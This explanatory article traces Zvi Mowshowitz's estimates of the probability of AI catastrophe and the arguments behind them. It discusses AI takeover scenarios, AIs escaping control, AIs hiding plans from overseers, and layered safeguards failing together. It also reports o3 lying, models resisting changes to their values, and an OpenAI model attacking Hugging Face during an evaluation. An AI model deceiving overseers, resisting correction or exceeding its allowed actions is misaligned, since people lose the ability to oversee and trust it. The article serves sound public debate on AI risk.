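# Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe

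## What Mowshowitz said and what the figure measures

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, covers artificial intelligence weekly. People who collect estimates of AI risk usually include his P(doom), his personal probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe means human extinction, or the permanent loss of either humanity's control over its future or most of that future's value. For some time the figure commonly attributed to him was about 60%, and since 2025 it has been about 70%. Mowshowitz treats the exact value as a guess and does not consider it very important.

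He studied mathematics at Columbia University and played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, and is one of about 50 players in its Hall of Fame. He also traded at Jane Street Capital and elsewhere, and ran a healthcare startup. Rob Wiblin gives this history in *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a 2024 podcast episode from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Complex Systems' *Bet on it*, another podcast interview, adds that he was a professional gambler for a time. He has therefore estimated odds for a living, but on games and markets, where a bettor soon learns whether he was wrong. His interest in AI goes back to a debate in the late 2000s between Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson. They argued over "foom", the idea that an AI past a certain level would rapidly make itself far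 more capable. Mowshowitz sided with Yudkowsky, and by early 2024 almost all his charitable giving had gone to MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality and similar groups. For over a decade, though, he left the subject to people with stronger mathematics. In 2020 he began writing about COVID-19, which grew into weekly posts, and in 2023 he turned to AI, writing 10,000 words or more a week. His output has since grown to five or more long posts a week, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*.

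### What a bare P(doom) leaves open

The term began as shorthand among rationalists, the online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing, and spread widely in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. Two people can give the same number and mean different things by it, because the number alone doesn't specify which outcomes count, by what date, or whether the speaker is assuming that someone will build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive work).

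P(doom) can refer to several outcomes. PauseAI, a campaign group that keeps a list of P(doom) values, says the term most often refers to AI taking over from humanity, but can also cover an AI-created biological weapon killing a large part of the population, social collapse after a cyberattack, or a nuclear war caused by AI. Humanity could survive any of the last three and recover. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* complains that people conflate AI takeover, human extinction and the loss of all future value, although their probabilities are probably quite different. An AI takeover that left people alive and content would not be an extinction, and whether it counted as "doom" would depend on the person making the estimate.

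The date matters because the probability of catastrophe by 2100 must be at least as high as the probability by 2035. PauseAI notes that the people on its list often give no time horizon, which makes their numbers hard to compare.

Then there is AGI. Most arguments for a high P(doom) concern systems at or above human level, so a speaker may be answering "how likely is catastrophe?" or "how likely is catastrophe if we build AGI?" Leaving aside disasters from weaker systems, the two are related like this:

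P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom given AGI)

Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI by some date, and a 75% chance of catastrophe if it comes, has an overall P(doom) of 60%. That person could honestly answer either "60%" or "75%". This 15-point gap is larger than the gap between the two figures quoted for Mowshowitz.

Yudkowsky would rather people stopped using p(doom). In the thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he compares it to the made-up AI timelines that people used to trade at parties. He suggests they instead ask each other for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction. Mowshowitz also has doubts about p(doom), but he gives a number when interviewers ask for one.

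### The statements of 2023 and 2024

An early estimate, from mid-2023, is 50%. It comes from *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, an episode of Nathan Labenz's AI podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*. The episode's web page is dated 1 January 1970, which is obviously wrong and is the zero point of many computer clocks. The mid-2023 date is based on the conversation, in which Labenz brings up a debate on AI risk with Max Tegmark and Yann LeCun, held on 22 June 2023, and mentions a recent tweet in which Mowshowitz asked whether to watch it.

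About 27 minutes in, Labenz suggests that Mowshowitz's position amounts to radical uncertainty, with every outcome about equally likely. Mowshowitz partly agrees and explains why he doesn't try harder to estimate the number precisely. He says the exact value matters if P(doom) is in single digits or lower, because the benefits of AI and the dangers of delay then start to become comparable to the risk of going ahead. If it is in the nineties, proceeding offers no real hope and more drastic actions start to make sense. Between these ranges, he thinks few actions are sensible at 10% but not at 90%, since the stakes on either side differ by far more than a factor of nine. He observes that many people say 5% or 10% and few put themselves near the middle, where he is: "I say 50% when I have to make a guess." He adds that his numbers ought to be shifting constantly.

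The claim about actions is disputable, since a government weighing a worldwide halt to AI development against decades of forgone medical progress might well decide one way at 10% and the other at 90%. But the claim does explain what kind of number the 50% was. Mowshowitz gave it in response to an interviewer's question, just after saying that he saw little use in refining it.

The evidence for 60% is weaker. A 2025 copy of a list of P(doom) values, on the site Sizzltek, includes among its references an interview that the podcaster Theo Jaffee published on 18 August 2023, "Zvi Mowshowitz - Rationality, Writing, Public Policy, and AI". Until someone finds the number in that recording, 60% as his figure for 2023 is only what other people attribute to him, whereas the 50% is in his own words. If he did say 60% in August, he had either moved by about ten points within a couple of months or rounded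 a vague belief differently on a different day. Neither would be surprising, given what he told Labenz about his numbers.

Mowshowitz's interview with 80,000 Hours, which Wiblin recorded on 1 February 2024 and released that April, is by far the fullest early account of his thinking. In the first 55 minutes, he sets out his worldview and goes through the safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but gives no percentage for doom. He says instead that once AI passes a certain level of capability, almost all possible outcomes are very bad. This doesn't give a probability, because some outcomes may be likelier than others, just as a good darts player hits the bullseye fairly often even though it covers little of the wall. To get from "most outcomes are bad" to "60%", one has to add a judgement about how well people will steer AI towards the good outcomes.

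Two other remarks in the episode slightly narrow the range of probabilities he could have in mind. Mowshowitz says that he agreed with Yudkowsky about the central point of the foom debate but not about his level of confidence, which rules out near-certainty. And when Wiblin asks which company he would trust most to build superhuman AI within a couple of years, he names Anthropic but says that "our odds are very much against us" whoever does it. This is a conditional probability, meaning that catastrophe is considerably more likely than not if AGI arrives within a few years. He doesn't assume it will arrive that soon, though, and picks 2034 as his example of a year in which the world might be on the verge of AGI. An overall figure of 50%, 60% or 70% would fit everything he says in the episode, so it is poor evidence for any particular number, though it is good evidence for his reasoning.

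All of these are spoken remarks, and Mowshowitz gives his writing more weight. In the spring of 2025, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Is o3 AGI?*, he told Labenz, "The posts are canon," meaning that the newsletter has what he thinks after reflection and the podcast has what he says off the cuff. By that standard, a figure from one of his posts would outrank any he has given on a podcast.

### What he counts as doom

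In the 2023 conversation on The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz said that if people are not very careful as AI approaches and passes human intelligence, the default result is "the death of every human on the planet", or at least a loss of control so bad that most people, himself included, would see "very little or no value" in the future that followed. In 2024 he said more starkly that all the humans would die and the universe would lose all its value.

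On his account, loss of control counts as a catastrophe only if it leads to a worthless future. If AIs ended up running the world and people flourished under them, that would be a catastrophe under the common definition, which includes any permanent loss of control, but apparently not under his. A pandemic that an AI helped to start and that killed a tenth of humanity would not count either, provided the survivors still had a future worth having. Because the common definition covers everything his does and more, his number would be the same or higher under it.

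Mowshowitz's description of a bad future is still ambiguous, because he compares that future both with the ones humanity might have had and with an ordinary future without AI. A comfortable but stagnant world might be a terrible loss compared with the best possible future and no loss compared with an ordinary one without AI.

His estimate also includes catastrophes in which AI systems do what they are told. In 2023 he guessed that perhaps half of the cases where humanity loses are total failures of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to. In the other half, people solve alignment as they usually understand it, then give the systems instructions without thinking through the consequences. With an overall estimate of 50%, each half accounts for roughly 25%. He also thought a sudden "foom", or runaway growth in AI capability, less likely than a slower development,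 so most of his estimate does not depend on it. The figure has little to do with the AI of the time. He called the language models of 2023 almost entirely positive and most fears about their misuse overblown.

He attached no date to the 50% and did not say whether it assumed AGI. The danger he describes begins only when systems near human level arrive, and he had for years expected such systems to arrive, so without a deadline the overall probability and the probability given AGI may be close. If he thought there was a 90% chance that AGI would come eventually, an overall 50% would mean about 56% given AGI. With a deadline such as 2030, the two numbers could differ greatly.

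### One significant figure

In September 2025 Labenz asked Mowshowitz whether his P(doom), which Labenz remembered as 70%, had come down at all. Mowshowitz reviewed the summer's good and bad news and concluded that his estimate had not changed much. He then objected to tracking it more finely, saying that "at most you get one significant figure" and that asking for two is unreasonable. The transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* is garbled at this point, but his meaning is clear.

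A significant figure is a digit that carries real information. With one significant figure, an estimate of 0.7 stands for anything from about 0.65 to 0.75, and 0.6 for anything from about 0.55 to 0.65. 60% and 70% are therefore adjacent values, and a shift in belief from 0.64 to 0.66 would change the estimate from one to the other. "At most" makes the estimate even less precise, since the evidence may not support even one digit.

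The remark goes further than what he said in 2023, when he argued that precision is of little use because the decisions come out the same. In 2025 he was saying that such precision isn't possible. The two claims are independent, but together they make it a mistake to quote him at "62%" or to treat a ten-point change in his estimate as a measurement.

### How the number goes wrong in citation

Some of the trouble is missing context. YesPress' *Zvi Mowshowitz* puts his P(doom) at "60-70%" without a date, definition or source. The range could mean that he is unsure between the two values, or that the writer merged figures from different years. PauseAI gives more context, linking each percentage on its list to a source and warning that definitions differ. But it still puts Mowshowitz in one column with Yudkowsky, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and a reader who skips the warning will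 read the column as a ranking of answers to one question.

Transcripts cause subtler errors. In the automatic transcript of a conversation that JD-P (2023) posted in November of that year, Mowshowitz introduces himself as "Steve Moshowitz", so a search for his name could easily miss it. On the page for the mid-2023 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, the chapter containing the 50% figure is titled "Probably of Due", evidently a mishearing of "probability of doom". A more serious error on the same page nearly reverses an argument. Mowshowitz is explaining Yudkowsky's point that alignment methods may stop working at exactly the moment when a system becomes dangerous. He is quoted as saying that the problems "may not have to be solved on the first try", although the context requires the opposite.

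The most consequential mistake is attributing Labenz's words to Mowshowitz. Some reference lists now give Mowshowitz 70% and date it to 6 September 2025, the day of the episode with the remark about significant figures. In that episode, Labenz says "70%". Mowshowitz says only that the number has not moved substantially, that if anything it has gone up, and that this was "not enough to move to 0.8". He lets the figure stand, which is a kind of assent. He had stated it himself that spring, in *Is o3 AGI?*: "my p(doom) has gone up to 0.7". The transcript of that conversation swaps the speakers in the later part, crediting the question about P(doom) to Mowshowitz and the answer to "S2".

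## The argument behind a figure above one half

Mowshowitz's guess of 70% rests on an argument that he has made many times, most systematically in 2023. Mowshowitz, in *Stages of Survival*, divides the possible futures into five:

1. The world never has AGIs. He calls this the "Dune solution", after the novels in which humanity has outlawed thinking machines.
2. Humans keep control of AGIs indefinitely and avoid catastrophe.
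3. Humans keep control and cause a catastrophe themselves.
4. AGIs take control, and the result is not catastrophic.
5. AGIs take control, and the result is catastrophic.

People disagree about which future belongs where, and Mowshowitz thinks they underrate how much of the disagreement over P(doom) comes from this.

### Few safe places to stop

He then labels possible states of the world with a letter for how advanced AI is and a number for how widely it is held. The number is 1 for a single, closely guarded system or owner, 2 for a few, and 3 for systems available to many people.

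| Stage | State of the world | Could it last without catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| a | No existing model could become an AGI without a new training run | Yes, if people manage to stop there |
| b | Some model could become an AGI with extra software around it, but nobody knows how | Perhaps, if nobody ever finds out |
| c | People know how, but no AGI exists yet | Unlikely, because the pressure to go ahead is huge |
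| d | AGIs exist, and humans control all the important ones | Most plausibly with one owner or a few |
| e | Some important AGIs are outside human control | Only if their share of power stops growing |
| f | Most AGIs are outside human control, but humans still control the future | He finds this close to contradictory |
| g | AGIs control the future | Only if they have a lasting reason to keep humans alive |
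| h | AGIs also spread through space | He gives no separate answer |

Mowshowitz thinks that by default the world moves down this table and from 1 towards 3, and that moving back is much harder. Suppose a company lets anyone download a model that could become an AGI (b3). Someone eventually works out the missing software (c3), and soon many people have an AGI (d3). Some of these people then set theirs free, on purpose or by mistake (e3). Mowshowitz doesn't find this far-fetched, because people had already tried hard to "free" Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Governments could try to hunt down the free AGIs, but an AGI could pay people to act for it, and investigators might be unable to show who was working for whom. If the free AGIs gain ground, the world ends up at g3, with many AGIs competing and humans no longer in charge.

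The trouble with g3 is that caring for humans takes resources. An AGI that sets aside land and energy for people is at a disadvantage to one that doesn't, so its concern for people would have to survive competition through many rapid rounds of change. Mowshowitz also considers whether humans might survive because they keep some skill that AGIs want to pay for, or because AGIs that need property rules among themselves also respect human property. He thinks history and game theory give little support to either possibility.

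That leaves stopping at a, perhaps holding at b, or reaching d with very few owners (d1 or d2), who must then stop everyone else from catching up. A single dominant AGI would also need less robust alignment than many competing ones, because competition would not erode its values. But on The Cognitive Revolution in August 2026, Mowshowitz described the choice between concentrated and dispersed control as picking one's poison. Either a small group controls everything, or nobody directs events and competition pushes people to hand more and more decisions to AIs.

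He calls the scheme a "fake framework", meaning a simplification to use only as far as it helps, and it contains no probabilities. A reader who commented under the post questioned its main premise, suggesting that an AGI might only match one Einstein, cost as much as half a data centre, and no more than double its ability through self-improvement. In that case AGIs would not displace humans, and the argument for moving down the table would be much weaker. The objection about price has not held up well. By August 2026 Mowshowitz was mentioning in passing an OpenAI model that spends $200 to write a codebase worth $200,000. The objection about ability matters more, because his argument requires AIs to go well beyond human level.

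### Two ways to lose

Alignment may fail. On The Cognitive Revolution in 2023, Mowshowitz explained that people will ask AIs to make the most money or get them the most dates, and that more money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal of getting the most of something. A strong enough optimiser will therefore seek power whatever it is asked to maximise. Asking for near-certainty has the same effect, since an AI can always do something more to make success slightly more likely. Selection can also produce power-seeking, without anyone setting a goal, if people make more copies of the systems that are best at persuading them or gathering resources. And when developers correct the bad behaviour they can see, the behaviour that fooled them remains.

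People disagree about how far this applies to real systems. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in his 2023 essay *Success without dignity* that nobody has settled whether a capable AI must behave like a "maximizer", and that modern training methods are not clearly set up to produce one. A person can ask for "the most money" and expect the listener to understand that fraud is not allowed. An AI that has learned human concepts might understand the request the same way.

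Humans may also lose even if alignment succeeds. In September 2025, on The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz described a world in which everyone has AI agents that do what their owners want. Some owners tell their agents to gather resources as aggressively as they can, and those agents and their owners end up with all the resources. Safeguards against rogue AIs would not help, because every agent is doing what its owner wants.

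The step from "AIs are more productive" to "humans lose everything of value" is the less developed half of his argument. Humans who own AIs don't have to out-work them, just as a landlord doesn't have to out-farm the tenants. The step assumes that owners will hand over more and more decisions to AIs to stay competitive, and that laws and taxes will give way under the same pressure. Mowshowitz believes both, and his reasons are plausible, but they are judgements about politics and economics more than findings about AI.

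### The arithmetic

A small formula shows how the two ways to lose can add up to more than one half. It is an illustration and not Mowshowitz's own model. Assume that somebody builds AGI. Let *a* be the chance that alignment works and *d* the chance of doom even so, and assume that failed alignment always means doom. Then:

P(doom) = (1 − a) + a·d

The chance of survival is therefore a × (1 − d), where a is the chance that alignment works and d is the chance that the aligned world still turns out badly.

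| Chance that alignment works (a) | Chance of doom even so (d) | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.7 |

The first two rows give the two figures quoted for Mowshowitz, and neither needs an extreme assumption. The third row matches his 2023 guess of 50%, split about evenly between the two ways to lose. The last row shows that someone could be almost sure alignment will work and still reach 70%, but only if they think an aligned world fails two times out of three.

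Under this formula, better alignment would reduce the risk substantially. Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.95 in the second row lowers P(doom) from 70% to 43%. That is still far above 5%, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from *d*.

Mowshowitz has never given a value for *d*, but his statements limit it. In August 2026 he told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that his P(doom) would stay above 5% even if alignment were perfectly solved. He also said that one particularly bad version of success would not lower it from 70%. In that version, superintelligent AIs do exactly what their users want, regardless of the effect on anyone else, and freely available models are as good as the best private ones. So *d* depends heavily on what kind of alignment people achieve and who gets the AIs. If half of all aligned worlds were like that one, with a 70% chance of doom, and the other half had a 10%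 chance, *d* would be 40%, the value in the second row.

The formula treats alignment as something that either works or doesn't, though Mowshowitz himself complains that people talk of alignment as "some sort of weird Boolean". It has no deadline. It ignores disasters from systems weaker than AGI, and it ignores worlds that choose not to build AGI, which Mowshowitz expects would have been among the most likely to survive it if they had built it. The assumption that failed alignment always means doom also raises the total. If humanity survived one in five alignment failures, the second row would give 60% instead of 70%.

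### Davidad's 5%

David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, ran a British government research programme on making AI provably safe until early 2026. His P(doom) was between 70% and 80% in 2022 and is now below 5%. He explained the change in the summer of 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*.

Davidad starts from experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it also began praising Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil along a single direction, so training on one virtue or vice shifts all the others. He thinks that human writing makes a model slightly good to begin with, and that constitutional training, in which a model learns from a written statement of the character it should have, makes it better. In his view, rewarding a model for passing automatic tests makes it worse, because it can pass by cheating. His example is o3, a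 2025 OpenAI model that he calls a pathological liar. He thinks the industry has learned from o3, since "a misaligned product doesn't sell".

Mowshowitz draws nearly the opposite lesson from o3. It lied constantly, but people used it for months because it reasoned better than any other model. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, flattered its users so much that many of them still demand its return. He accepts that customers value reliability, and that this is partly why Anthropic has done well, but he thinks they value capability more. His account supports both men to some extent, since he says he dropped o3 as soon as other models were good enough. Customers did punish the lying, but slowly, even though it was easy to see, and they can't punish a fault they haven't noticed. Davidad expects serious faults to show, because he thinks good and bad traits come together, but he makes an exception for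 a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly outrun its training in good behaviour.

Mowshowitz also doubts that all developers will switch to the better method. He says plans that require everyone to "just" do something fail because people don't do it. He thinks that even if all developers switched, 95% confidence in constitutional training would be far too high, given the behavior of Claude, the Anthropic model trained largely this way.

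In his best-known reply, Mowshowitz argues that if alignment has a 95% chance of working, P(doom) is at least 5%, and it equals 5% only if nothing else can go wrong. Setting a = 0.95 in the formula gives 0.05 + 0.95·d. He calls solving alignment only "the price of admission" because catastrophe could still follow.

That is correct, but Davidad hadn't overlooked it. Labenz's short summary of Davidad's case left out how Davidad divides up his 5%. He gives about 1% to being wrong about AIs growing wise, and about 1% to each of four other risks: an economy that crowds humans off the land they need for food, a biological attack, a military strike with an unproven AI weapon, and a war between two powerful coalitions. In the formula, *a* is about 0.99 and *d* about 0.04. Davidad's list includes Mowshowitz's worry that AIs will outcompete humans, at about 1%.

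So the disagreement about aligned worlds is over the size of *d*, and part of it is about what counts as doom. Davidad considers it "100% inevitable" that biological humans will gradually lose all their power, over roughly a century, and he doesn't think this is necessarily bad. He believes that there are moral truths, that AIs are coming to perceive them, and that people can flourish without being in charge. Mowshowitz says he writes about AI partly to prevent gradual disempowerment, so the two could agree about what will happen over the next century and still give very different estimates.

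Other people can't easily check the inputs to either man's estimate. Davidad's confidence comes largely from long conversations with models, and he says listeners shouldn't change their views because of how confident he is. The remaining evidence, that traits spread during training, is a good reason for more hope about alignment, but it falls well short of justifying a figure of 99%.

### Karnofsky's layers

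Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and has a large financial stake in it through his wife, a co-founder. In *Success without dignity* he puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. He thinks AIs of roughly human level might be kept under control by fairly simple measures, such as training AIs to report dangers in other AIs, trying intensively to provoke bad behaviour, and training that acts on a model's internal states. Well-behaved AIs might then greatly outnumber the others and help with what comes next by doing alignment research, making the case for regulation or fixing security holes. He expects all of this to be badly flawed, but compares it to a bednet full of holes, which may still save someone from malaria.

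He has since become more hopeful about the outcome, though not about people's conduct. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (July 2025), he gives things about a 50% chance of going well if humanity stays reckless, and rates its handling of AI close to 0 out of 10.

When Labenz described this approach as defence in depth, Mowshowitz answered with a traders' saying, that in a crisis all correlations go to 1. If four safeguards each miss one attack in ten and their failures are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through, and the last three safeguards add nothing. Mowshowitz expects a sufficiently strong optimiser to find the attacks that every safeguard misses. He thinks that at about the same level of ability, an AI also learns to hide its plans and predict how its overseers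 will react, so it misbehaves only when misbehaving will work. A long record of caught attempts would then be poor evidence of safety, because it would come from AIs not yet good enough to avoid getting caught. Karnofsky has himself made a similar point, that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to do nothing but help until people had put it in charge of everything.

Davidad's plan relies on independence too. He imagines 20 AIs working together, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of turning on its users, and says a majority would never do so at once. He is right for all practical purposes if the chances are independent. But if the AIs share a flaw and all turn on the same day, the risk is still one in a thousand per day, or about 31% over a year. He would reduce the correlation by varying the models and their instructions, which depends on whether models that learn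 from similar data by similar methods can differ enough.

Mowshowitz and Karnofsky agree more than this exchange suggests. Karnofsky admits that several of his measures will weaken as AIs improve, but his plan doesn't require them to last. He told 80,000 Hours that a few months with human-level AIs could yield "millions of person-years" of work on safety. Mowshowitz grants that layered safeguards might provide a little time, and that it might be enough. They disagree about how much AIs could achieve in that time. Karnofsky's essay also covers only takeover, so it has little bearing on Mowshowitz's scenario of obedient agents.

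### Multiplying doubtful steps

In his reply to Davidad, Mowshowitz wrote, "I'm doing the thing where I multiply chances of failure". Four things have to happen: constitutional training has to work in theory, it has to work in practice, everyone has to use it, and the resulting world has to go well. If each has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones succeed, the chance that all four succeed is 41%, which puts P(doom) at 59%.

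One objection is that the steps are related, since a world careful enough to get alignment right is probably better than average at handling what follows. The formula allows for this, because *d* is the chance of doom in worlds where alignment has worked. But people tend to judge each step against an average world, which overstates the total risk. The chain also counts only one route to success. Mowshowitz says it wouldn't surprise him much if some third, still undiscovered method of alignment turned out to be the one that works.

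The same method can just as easily make doom look unlikely. Suppose that catastrophe requires AIs to seek power, hide it, defeat every safeguard and keep control afterwards. If each step has an 80% chance, the probability of doom is 41%. The result depends heavily on which outcome is assumed to require several conditions, and Mowshowitz and Karnofsky make opposite assumptions. Karnofsky regards AI takeover as "a pretty specific event" and thinks the burden of proof is on those who confidently predict it. Mowshowitz regards survival as the specific event, because it requires a stable end state and a path to it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Success without dignity* takes a position in between, arguing that a good outcome takes more than the absence of bad luck because inventors have rarely foreseen or controlled the long-term effects of their technology. That argument supports moderate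 pessimism, but no particular number.

### Where he finds hope

Mowshowitz places some of his hope in government action. In *Stages of Survival* he calls stopping at stage a "relatively promising", because an AGI would still require a new training run, which governments can target. In 2026 he suggested that the US government begin by waiving antitrust law so that AI companies could make safety agreements with one another, and that it open talks with China. He thinks such steps could achieve a lot but still not be enough.

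Mowshowitz's technical hope is for AIs that want to become more virtuous. MIRI compares alignment to a moon shot, in which a rocket pointed roughly at the sky will miss. Mowshowitz replied on The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that a rocket that could correct its course might arrive. Each generation of AI would help train the next and try to make it better than itself. He argues that if each generation only tried to preserve the previous one's values, errors would build up, as in a copy of a copy. This plan has AIs doing the work of alignment, which he says people have warned against for decades, but he sees no other option in the time available.

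An AI that cared about everyone would help avoid both ways to lose. It might refuse to take part in the competition between users, whereas an obedient AI would serve its user and leave that competition as fierce as before.

The nearest thing to an example is Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024. In tests it did more than other models to defend its values when someone tried to change them. Mowshowitz thinks later versions lost some of its character because Anthropic used so much reinforcement learning to make them good at coding. He suggests training a newer model in the old way, without teaching it to code, and letting it pass any programming work to another model. But an AI that defends its values will also resist correction if those values are wrong, and he considers openness to correction very valuable and believes humanity can give it up only once. He doesn't think any existing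 model is close to robust enough for his plan. He also says that he is not a machine learning expert and that people should take his specific ideas "with copious amounts of salt".

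## How the figure moved from 2023 to 2026

Mowshowitz's P(doom) has clearly risen once, by the spring of 2025, and it stayed at about 70% through three later conversations with Labenz. He last answered a direct question about it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's Mic Works!* (19 March 2026). He mentioned the same figure in passing in August 2026.

| Date | Venue | Figure | Who said it | Reason given |
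|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | The Cognitive Revolution | 50% | Mowshowitz | A guess, which he saw little use in refining |
| August 2023 | Interview with Theo Jaffee | 60% | Other people attribute it to him | Unconfirmed |
| February 2024 (recorded) | 80,000 Hours | None | n/a | Almost all outcomes are bad once AI is capable enough |
| 21 April 2025 | The Cognitive Revolution | 0.7, "gone up" | Mowshowitz | RL was making models less aligned, and nobody seemed concerned |
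| 6 September 2025 | The Cognitive Revolution | 70% | Labenz; Mowshowitz let it stand | Chip policy and RL outweighed longer timelines |
| 19 March 2026 | The Cognitive Revolution | 7 out of 10 | Mowshowitz | Good news from Anthropic, bad news about speed and government |
| 4 August 2026 (recorded) | The Cognitive Revolution | 70% | Labenz, then Mowshowitz | None; he used it as a baseline |

### How it reached 70%

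Mowshowitz said in April 2025 that his estimate had gone up, but he didn't say from what. The rise was about ten points if the previous figure was 60%, or twenty if it was the 50% he gave in 2023.

He didn't say when the figure rose either, but his reasons suggest the rise was recent. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's POV*, recorded soon after the US election of November 2024, he was unimpressed by o1-preview, an early OpenAI "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. He compared it to a student who tries very hard but isn't that bright, and doubted more thinking time would fix this. He also thought the returns from simply adding data and computing power were declining, though the labs might find another way forward.

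By April OpenAI had released o3, and Mowshowitz was far more impressed. But he told The Cognitive Revolution that the advance was mainly in using tools, and that o3 was obviously not AGI. He worried about its lying, which seemed to him worse than o1's, and he thought GPT-4.1 also seemed less aligned than the model before it. He saw a pattern in which more reinforcement learning produced more misalignment, and little sign that the companies were trying hard to stop it. Of his reasons, only the evidence about reinforcement learning was new.

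The evidence was fairly thin, because the models he compared differed in more than the amount of RL and he was partly relying on users' reports. OpenAI's own testing gave him some support, since the company reported that o3 hallucinated twice as often as its predecessor. This was a good reason for a small revision like his move from 60% to 70%.

Mowshowitz also said that his own reasoning would put the number higher. He lowered it to account for the outside view (roughly, how such predictions usually turn out), the chance that his model of the world is wrong, and the fact that other people are more optimistic. So the 70% is a blend. For example, if his own argument gave 90%, and he gave one-third of the weight to people who say 30%, he would end up at 70%. These numbers are invented, but with a blend like this, his P(doom) could rise because other people became gloomier, even if his own argument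 hadn't changed.

Labenz remarked that a 30% chance of survival sounded generous given everything else Mowshowitz had said. Besides uncertainty, Mowshowitz's biggest reason for hope was that superintelligence might take a while. If gains in raw intelligence tapered off, people could spend years getting more out of existing models, and perhaps cure diseases with them, before facing the harder problems. He was also grateful that models were misbehaving openly before they could do much damage.

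### The September 2025 update

That summer he got some of the delay he had hoped for. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the chance of AGI in 2025 had fallen by a factor of ten or more in four months, and that the chances for 2026 and 2027 had fallen too. His shortest timelines had depended on sudden jumps in ability, and none had come. GPT-5 was on trend, but because OpenAI had given that name to a modest advance, he inferred that the company had nothing much stronger ready. Two companies' models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, but he discounted this somewhat because one of the two problems that are normally very hard was easier that year, and no model scored on the other.

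His estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030 had hardly changed, though. A two-year delay in AGI lowers an estimate of doom with no deadline only if people use the two years well, and in the rest of his update he said they were using them badly.

The United States had legalized sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Mowshowitz feared that it would also allow sales of the more advanced B30A. He said this would greatly weaken America's technical position, even with the government taking 15% of the proceeds. He also took it as a sign that the government's main purpose in AI was to sell chips. He complained that Washington was also fighting wind power and, to a large extent, solar power and batteries, which would leave the country short of energy.

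Chip sales are the more disputable half of the bad news. They presumably affect his estimate indirectly, because helping China catch up leaves American companies less room to slow down, and because a government that puts sales first is unlikely to handle harder decisions well. Labenz said in his introduction that he either disagreed with Mowshowitz about the H20 in particular or was extremely unsure. Someone who thinks selling chips to China would make an agreement with it easier could count the same news as good.

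The other half was again RL. Mowshowitz thought the evidence that it damages alignment had grown, and developers were using more of it with each generation. He therefore expected the next models to be less aligned by default, "unless someone does something about it". On balance his estimate rose but stayed below 0.8.

### March 2026: a wash

Six months later he thought Anthropic might be doing something about it. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had been very pessimistic about getting an AI whose values would survive repeated self-improvement, but that Anthropic's models now showed signs of a "basin", a region of possible characters that a system tends to move further into once it is there. In this basin, the system wants to become more virtuous, which is what he had hoped for in 2025.

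He had also worried for years about an "alignment tax", the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. He now thought the world had been "absurdly lucky", because the better-aligned models were also the more useful ones. Anthropic seemed to him slightly ahead, which made it more likely that the company with the best approach would be the one to attempt superintelligence, though he still didn't think that company was the favourite to succeed.

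He weighed this against the speed of progress, which he called too fast, and the government's treatment of Anthropic in a dispute with the Department of War over domestic surveillance. He described the net effect as "kind of a wash" and stayed at seven.

Mowshowitz's estimate was 70% in both September and March, but his views changed substantially in between. He became more hopeful about alignment and more worried about pace and politics.

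### August 2026: Ball and Hugging Face

On 3 August 2026 Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, tweeted that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well". Mowshowitz had been dealing with the tweet just before he recorded his next conversation with Labenz for The Cognitive Revolution, in which he said that good odds would take more than moderate prudence. He said that even a lot of prudence would leave a large chance of failure unless countries cooperated to a degree that has little precedent. He added that the world wasn't on course for even moderate prudence.

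Only the first of these points contradicts Ball, whose claim is conditional. Someone could believe that the chance of doom is 20% if people are moderately prudent and 90% if they aren't. If they also put the chance of moderate prudence at 29%, they would agree with Ball's tweet and still have a P(doom) of 70%. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than this hypothetical person because he also rejects the 20%. Ball signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in favour of slowing AI development, so he does not simply advocate speed, but he stressed that he meant a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's.

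Mowshowitz's main example of missing prudence was a recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) date the attack to July in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name. They say the public learned in August that things were much worse than the first announcements had implied. Mowshowitz was speaking on 4 August, so he may not have known how bad they were.

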